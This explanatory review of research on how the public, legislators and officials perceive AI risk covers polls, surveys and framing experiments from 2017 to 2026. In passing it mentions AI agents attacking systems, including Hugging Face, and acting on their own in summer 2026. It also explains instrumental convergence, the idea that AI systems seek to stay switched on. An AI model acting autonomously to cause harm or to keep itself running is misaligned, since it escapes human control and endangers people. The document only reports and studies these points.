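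He then compared the number of tweets week by week. Interest in AI was growing everywhere, and two rising lines will appear to be connected even if neither affects the other, so his main model allowed for the trend and for the tendency of one week to resemble the last. He used it to estimate how many more tweets members of Congress sent in a week when public activity was one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a number normally varies) higher than usual.

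| Frame | Usual tweets by Congress per week | Extra tweets when the public was more active | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the p-values for innovation and AI in general are below that threshold. A second model, which used the previous two weeks to predict the next and also included the newspaper, gave similar results. Schiff concluded that the public can draw Congress's attention to AI, but that this influence appears only when people discuss the economic side.

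The result for ethics is less clear than this suggests. The estimate is a 13% increase, and with about two such tweets a week from the whole of Congress, even a real effect would be hard to detect. The gap between the estimates for ethics and innovation is also small compared with the uncertainty in each. The safer conclusion is that he found evidence of public influence on economic questions but not enough evidence of it on ethical ones. He found hardly any sign of an effect for competition.

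People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. Many presumably work in technology or have something to sell, and only about 5% of their tweets were about ethics, against 19% about innovation. Among members of Congress, the share of AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none in early 2017 to around half by the end of 2019, while the public's share rose only slightly. The people using the hashtag probably did not persuade members of Congress to take more interest in ethics. Campaigners, academics and congressional staff are more likely to have done so.

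Schiff warns that the links do not prove cause, because one event can prompt both the public and Congress to tweet in the same week. This would be a greater problem in a study of 2026, when an attack by AI agents could alarm voters and senators on the same day. His data also end three years before ChatGPT. He notes that an "AI safety" frame has since become popular, but he did not measure it separately, so his results do not show whether public fear of losing control of AI influences politicians.

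### Three camps and their founding texts

Politicians also take ideas from people with a complete view of what AI is for. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts they chose to represent the main camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Problem* that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity unless governments can halt its development worldwide. The investor Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that technology can solve any material problem and that regulation stands in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), in its research philosophy, asks researchers to work with marginalised communities and to refuse to build harmful systems.

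For each text, they asked what future it describes, who gains and loses, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change. They found that the three camps disagree about almost everything, but each presents the future as fixed unless people accept its remedy. They call this determinism and argue that it narrows the choices governments consider.

The label "determinist" fits Andreessen best, since he treats progress through free markets as the only way to prosperity. It fits the others less well, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects catastrophe only if governments fail to act, which assumes that they can act, and DAIR says outright that people can reshape or reject AI. A better criticism is that each camp offers too few remedies. A government could address this by comparing a global halt with less drastic measures.

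One text per camp is also a small sample. DAIR's text is a statement of how it does research rather than a forecast, so it leaves out much of what critics of AI companies say elsewhere, including their complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. An academic paper about existential risk might have contained more doubt and more remedies than the campaigning text.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same determinism in government policy. Their examples include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the computing power behind a model to decide when extra rules applied. They read this as a belief that more computing power always means more danger. But a regulator who doesn't believe this could choose the same threshold simply because computing power can be measured before anyone knows what a model can do.

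They acknowledge that they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. Andreessen's manifesto attacks both existential risk and technology ethics as enemies of progress, and two years later Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that existential risk and social equity were both ideological fixations. The similarity suggests a connection, but Kratsios may have taken the idea from Andreessen, from someone they both knew, or from a political outlook they shared.

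Interviews could help separate these possibilities. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined newspaper articles and social media posts with interviews of 57 AI professionals. The need to explain AI to colleagues, friends and family was one reason they described it as they did. Politicians' advisers and speechwriters could similarly explain where a phrase came from, what they cut, and whom they expected to persuade.

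## Surveys of the public and of officials

In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters endorsed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. It was easy to agree with because it mentioned no downsides and respondents did not have to choose between AI and another problem. Pollsters have since asked about AI in many other ways, so a witness preparing for a hearing can learn a good deal about what legislators' constituents believe.

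About 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

### What people worried about in 2026

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half considered innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, which is President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

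Keeping AI under human control is hard to object to, and people can take it to mean different things. One person may be thinking of a drone, another of a computer that decides who gets a loan, and another of an AI that nobody can switch off. A politician can conclude from the answer that the phrase is popular, but not that eight in ten Americans share Yoshua Bengio's worry.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, separated the two main dangers and got a clearer result. It found that 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The news that summer had been full of agents acting on their own, so a lack of recent examples does not explain why more people chose misuse. Like most of the governments that spoke in the Security Council in 2023, they may find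 it easier to imagine a person causing harm than an AI agent doing so.

In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

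Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is awkward for Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who have delivered some of the best-known warnings. But distrust may increase support for the policies they ask for. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while those who trusted the government or saw greater risks were more inclined to. If this still holds, an executive who won the public's trust could reduce support for regulation.

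Good evidence from outside the United States is scarcer. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features independently, so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

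People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the proposals' other features. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it could have been due to chance. People in five countries also preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement an international system would need most. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules.

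The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so "safety" did not necessarily mean safety from a runaway system. The researchers also finished before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

### How many people fear extinction?

Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Within weeks, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

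The two questions measure different things. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that could happen, and its 73% includes the 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. Respondents to the ABC poll rated how large the risk was, in a list that also included hacking (73% saw a high risk) and the loss of many jobs (65%). Someone can be very concerned about a small chance of a terrible event. In the 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger cite, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Someone with that estimate could reasonably be among Quinnipiac's 73% but not the ABC poll's 33%.

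Much of the remaining difference depends on which answers a pollster adds together. If Quinnipiac had reported only the people who were "very" concerned, its figure would have been 38%, close to the ABC poll's.

Results from two other polls fell within this range or slightly below it. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported on a Reuters/Ipsos survey of voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

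| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by CNA | Ended 5 October | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% agreed |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, reported by The Pulse of NH | October | Size of the risk of human extinction | 33% "high risk" |
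| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May to 3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The figures are lower when the questions are about what will probably happen rather than what could happen. Nearly three-quarters of Americans worry about AI and human survival, but only about a quarter of voters expect the worst. A campaigner could accurately cite the first figure to a senator and a lobbyist the second, so the senator should check which question each figure answers.

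### Agreement and priority

Voters who agree that AI is dangerous may still not care much about it at an election. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), from Fox News, reported that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. Yet when The Argument asked voters about their top two issues days later, 6% included AI.

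Survey respondents can call any number of issues urgent, but a question that asks for their top two makes them choose. The top-two question is closer to the choice a voter makes at an election and to what a legislator with limited time wants to know.

Jain found that 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their top two priorities. Since 27% thought extinction was likely, only about 2% held that view and also made AI a priority. Most of the 6% who made AI a priority therefore had some other reason.

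Some people who agreed that human extinction was likely may have cared more about other issues because they had not thought hard about the question. Others may expect extinction in the distant future, or doubt that a vote would make any difference. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press about AI, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

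Many Americans share that worry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing concern among the young, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. In 2023, Richard Blumenthal mistook a remark by Altman about human survival for one about employment, though employment was a real concern for his voters.

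AI may well have risen in voters' priorities after The Argument's poll, which ended before the attack on Hugging Face. By October, AI had become a significant issue in the midterm campaign, according to CNA. Data centres, which voters can see and blame for their electricity bills, probably contributed as much to this as rogue agents did.

### Experts and the public

An older comparison suggests that laypeople on average rate the danger of AI higher than specialists do, although people who brief politicians often assume that laypeople underestimate it. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and severity of 18 possible harms, from biased algorithms and financial instability to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation.

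Voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and damage. They thought existential risks were more likely, and were especially worried about the damage from misuse. They also wanted slower development, while experts were more willing to maintain or increase the pace. But both groups thought existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms and would do more damage.

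The study does not show which group was right. The experts knew more about the technology, but some of them were building it and had reasons to play down the harm. The researchers emailed 8,000 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences and offered each $50 for ten minutes' work, but only about 1.5% took part. Those who did may have been unusually interested in risk, or unusually keen to correct what they regarded as hype.

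More than half of each group wanted treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage the risks. The survey offered these as a single answer, so it does not show how many people wanted a treaty. The combined answer may also be why American voters seemed more supportive of international oversight here than in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, where they had to weigh it against national rules.

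In a newer comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg defined elites as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. These people preferred safety to innovation less strongly than everyone else did. Few of them would be AI experts, but many people who attend briefings and summits fit the description. A minister may therefore be less cautious about AI than voters are, even before hearing from any company.

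### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities. The first, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents, and the second, in May and June 2023, had 504. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
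| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Republicans' views shifted most, which narrowed the gap between the parties on regulation from 32 points to 16. Democrats and Republicans already had similar expectations of what AI would do, and disagreed more about whether the government should intervene.

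The officials' main fears differed from those of the Center for AI Safety. Looking ahead to 2050, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. About a quarter did not know how AI would affect international conflict. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. García Martínez found a similar lack of knowledge among the British parliamentarians she briefed, but she was promoting a campaign. Hatz and colleagues were not, and they relied on the officials' own assessments of how informed they were.

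ChatGPT may have caused the change, but Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. Altman's Senate testimony and the one-sentence statement both came in May 2023, so the second survey took place when AI risk was getting more publicity than it ever had. An official who had tried a chatbot, read about Altman and seen the word "extinction" in a headline probably could not have said which of these had mattered.

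### How a new issue becomes partisan

At first, AI was not a partisan issue in the United States. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of state legislators and the history of four state laws to explain how that can change. It identifies four factors that can divide the parties: how politicians define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of.

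How the problem was defined mattered in Idaho in 2019, when the legislature considered a bill about software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first said the software could be racially biased, but some legislators denied that this problem existed. The Republican sponsor then focused on secrecy, arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact. He dropped the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

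In Illinois, some Republicans' support for regulating AI in hiring depended on the remedy. In 2019 both parties supported a law that required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no means of enforcement.

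In 2021 Colorado passed a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms on a party-line vote. Insurance and business groups were on one side and civil-rights and consumer groups on the other, and no academics testified. A 2022 law temporarily barred the police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition technology. It was stricter, but six academics supported it and some Republicans voted for it. The companies that develop the technology opposed the bill but had little support from its users, such as police bodies, which were divided. Including schools also helped the bill, because the parties already had fixed positions on policing.

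Jacobson and colleagues call this last tactic "subsystem shopping". A subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and habits of thought that surrounds a field such as insurance or education. A new issue like AI could fit into several subsystems, so its supporters can look for the one where they will meet the least resistance. Commercial interests can do this too. A trade association for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill because the software threatened their business by letting more defendants go home without paying bail.

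The survey of legislators fits this account. In 2021 and 2022, 73% of those surveyed thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the parties differed by only 6 points. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, against 38% of Republicans. Republicans also placed much more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was only a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak law as a first step and Republicans accepted it hoping no more would follow.

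Only 129 offices in 44 states responded to the survey, which was emailed to 7,355 legislators. The response rate was about 2%, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. The four laws examined all passed, so the selection leaves out any bill that a partisan fight killed. None of the four concerned misuse by terrorists or AI escaping human control, and all came before ChatGPT.

### The parties in late 2026

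Fears about losing control of AI were a likely subject for agreement between the parties, because the problem was new, had no racial or economic history, and had scientists as its most prominent spokesmen. To some extent the parties did agree. In October 2026, 61% of Republican voters and 80% of Democratic voters wanted stricter regulation of AI, CNA reported. Steve Bannon, a hard-right ally of Trump, and Bernie Sanders both called for federal action. Few Americans thought that either party had an advantage on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

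But Democrats and Republicans no longer seemed to agree about the danger itself, although local officials from both parties largely had in 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

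The gap between the parties may have grown during the year. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. By October, the Associated Press and NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Part of the drop among Republicans could be due to differences in whom the pollsters reached. But Republicans may also have been responding to Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax. Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that, once an issue divides the parties, people tend to follow their own side's leaders.

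The parties also differed on issues related to AI. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. A witness who presents AI safety as part of the campaign against data centres may please Democrats but lose Republican votes, while one who talks about human control keeps both audiences. That witness would still have to propose a remedy eventually. Members of both parties can support incident reporting, but Sanders's ban or a strong federal regulator would test whether their agreement is any deeper than it was in Illinois.

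### Before and after the autumn debates

Two pollsters each repeated a question they had asked before the summer's incidents and the September speeches, and neither found a clear increase in concern. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, the figure was 53%.

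The Reuters/Ipsos question is more relevant, because people can expect AI to make their daily lives worse without thinking it will escape control. Its result does not prove that the speeches had no effect. Opinion could have fallen and recovered in the fourteen months between the two surveys. The warnings may have alarmed some voters while Trump reassured others. Or most of the people open to the idea may have accepted it by 2025, so that the incidents strengthened their belief without persuading more people. Both pollsters had also finished before British MPs questioned the companies and before the American elections.

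A rise in concern would be equally hard to explain. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its September survey, but its interviews ended on 21 September. Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council on 23 September, so their speeches cannot have caused that rise. If YouGov had started a week later, the same numbers would have looked like an effect of the meeting.

This mistake is especially easy to make with hearings because legislators tend to hold them when people are already worried. An attack or a resignation makes the news, voters become anxious, and a committee calls witnesses. A poll taken afterwards reflects all of these events, not only the hearing. Some of the increase may also have begun long before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought the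 government had done too little to regulate AI, based on interviews in February and March 2026. Chance also plays a part, since two polls of about a thousand people each can easily differ by three or four points when nobody has changed their mind.

Interviewing the same people again removes one of these problems, because a change in the results can't come from interviewing different people. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reinterviewed 93% of the people it had interviewed in the winter. It finished on 19 July, too early to measure opinion in the autumn, but another round with the same people could show who changed their minds. It would still be hard to show that a hearing changed them, because people who watch hearings about AI also read news about AI. To separate the effects of the two, researchers have to choose at random who hears the argument.

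## Experiments on how wording changes listeners' views

If researchers choose at random who gets a warning about AI, and enough people take part, those who get it will be similar to those who don't in their politics, age and exposure to news. A clear difference between the two groups' answers then probably comes from the warning. But these experiments lose realism, because most participants are paid volunteers who read a text at home and answer questions minutes later.

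### The claim that extinction is a distraction

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this line. Scientific American published a similar argument, along with a complaint that too much AI research comes from companies or from academics they fund.

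Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the steps of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk attracts hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation. It is also said to let companies turn public discussion towards the future, and to lead politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

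Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. The executives signed the one-sentence statement alongside academics, politicians and people from civil society. Sam Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for a licensing agency is also hard to describe as a plea for self-regulation.

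One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he is not a neutral judge. Readers can still check the objections, which show that the critics have not proved their case but do not rule out that distraction occurs.

The claim could also be about either a person's concern or an institution's time. A reader who has just learned that AI might kill everyone may care less about biased algorithms. A parliament that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for biased algorithms, even if every member still cares about both.

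### Three tests with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that these narratives distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

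Each study had four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style between newspapers would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

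Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the researchers also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests. The table gives the difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
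|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
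| Immediate risks: likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range, which is modest but a lot for five headlines. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, though only one clearly. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

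The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how large an impact people expected from immediate harms. It barely misses the significance threshold after adjustment, and a critic could fairly call it a sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi measured the same thing again in June with more people and found a small increase. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a real fall as large as May's is unlikely. The procedure differed slightly, because each person rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June.

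One weakness is that the control group read nothing about AI. The headlines about extinction may have raised concern about immediate harms by reminding people that AI is powerful, and a neutral story about AI might have done the same. A control group that read neutral AI news would have shown how much of the effect came from the mention of extinction.

Participants could also rate both extinction and bias a nine, since rating one risk highly didn't require rating the other lower. Legislators have to divide a fixed number of hours and a fixed budget, and Hoes and Gilardi measured neither. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, also treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.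 It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

Hearings provide a little evidence about whether warnings about human survival draw institutions' attention away from other issues. The senators who questioned Altman in May 2023 heard his earlier warning about human survival and still spent much of their time on jobs, elections and music. One hearing cannot settle the question. That would require counting committee hours and research grants over several years and estimating how legislators would otherwise have used them.

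### Human-like language and alarming content

When Clément Delangue complained to the Security Council about "anthropomorphic framing", he assumed that describing AI as if it were a person changes what people believe about it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this assumption on Americans between January and May 2026. They received 900 responses through Prolific and kept the 815 from people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

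All participants answered questions about AI, read excerpts from three articles and answered questions again. Four groups, of 162 to 191 people each, read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation. Two of these groups read about language models such as those behind ChatGPT, and two about the recommendation systems that choose what a website shows its users. For each technology, one group's text described it in human-like terms and the other's did not. In the human-like version, for example, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

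Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how much the groups' answers changed. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no effect, which was useful here because the main finding was that the language made little difference. When they combined the two technologies, twelve of the thirteen measures, including fear of losing control of AI, favoured no difference, and the other was inconclusive. However, the result on loss of control was inconclusive for the texts about language models alone, and politicians mostly discuss those systems.

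A fifth group of 97 people read alarming articles about AI's catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became markedly more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The result for their fear of losing control was inconclusive, which is surprising given the articles' subject.

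The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and asked everyone in the same order. Some of the loss of confidence may therefore have come from the later questions being harder to answer optimistically. The result about society is more reliable because it rests on a single question.

The experiment suggests that a text's claims about AI matter more than whether it says that a model "thinks", which is partly reassuring for speakers who use such words as shorthand. But the researchers made mild edits to neutral articles, and Dario Amodei's "fanatically devoted collective" is much stronger than any example they quote. People who hear such language for years might also react differently from people who read it once. The group that read the alarming articles described a chatbot in more human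 terms afterwards, so frightening content may spread the style that Delangue dislikes.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. One of Kestin's objections was that language models may understand human values better than older kinds of AI would, because they learn from human writing.

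In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the researchers averaged the midpoints. About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered before the event, 113 after it, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

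The average estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people and leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
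| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall increase, based only on the 35 people who changed their answers. Of these, 29 went up and 6 went down. That split is 3,734 times as probable if the true chance of going up was 29 in 35 as it is if each person was equally likely to go up or down. All nine newcomers who changed their answers went up, which gives a ratio of 2 to the ninth power, or 512. These ratios make luck a poor explanation for the increases, but they do not show what caused them.

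The survey had no control group. The speech may have persuaded people, but so may Kestin's questions, a conversation with a neighbour, or an hour spent thinking about a question they had first answered in a hurry. Some people may have given a higher number after the talk out of politeness, although the survey was anonymous. To test the effect of the event as a whole, the organisers could have chosen attendees at random from the people who wanted to come, and also surveyed those who weren't chosen.

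In addition, only half the audience answered both surveys. Forty people answered the first but not the second, and some of them may have been bored or unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average increase across all 129 would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more worried than most, and more willing to be persuaded. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority had little room to rise, since it was already at 93%. It reached 96%, a difference of two or three people, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

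Soares, who gave the talk and wrote the book it was based on, wrote the study of its effect with Kestin, who chaired the discussion. Soares would presumably have been less eager to publish a finding that nobody had changed their mind. This does not make their numbers wrong, and they reported that the experts moved slightly in the opposite direction. But they chose the questions and the event, and an independent team would have had less stake in the result.

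The difference between newcomers and experts is the most interesting result for anyone who briefs officials. Most of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so they would belong near the top of the table. But only 15 people in the table knew a little about the argument, and only 10 called themselves experts. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity after the event, so the talk could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

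The study cannot show whether newcomers changed their views because they were hearing strong arguments for the first time or because they did not yet know the best replies. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, favours an explanation based on missing knowledge. He surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed, and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as staying switched on. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so worry may lead to knowledge. At Harvard, people's familiarity with the argument did not predict their estimates before the talk.

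### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and people chose the most and the least compelling.

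The message about jobs did best on average, and the one about children was close enough behind that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend both. The message about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance in who saw which message.

The researchers explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, because this would increase political demand for rules against AI's risks, including catastrophic ones.

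All four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State or the Centre for Future Generations, which all do advocacy or communications. The Centre's *From catastrophic to concrete* presents the paper as joint work by the three organisations. The authors know a great deal about campaigns, but they also have an interest in finding that the right message will mobilise the public. Their advice contradicts the approach of many people who share their worries about AI, so they aren't simply telling their allies what they want to hear.

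The data support narrower advice, that a campaigner with room for one line on an American petition would probably do better to mention jobs than extinction. Because participants had to choose between messages, the experiment shows how the messages rank but not whether any of them works. Any of them, whatever its rank, might persuade thousands of people or hardly anyone. Participants also didn't sign anything, and people are often wrong about what would make them act.

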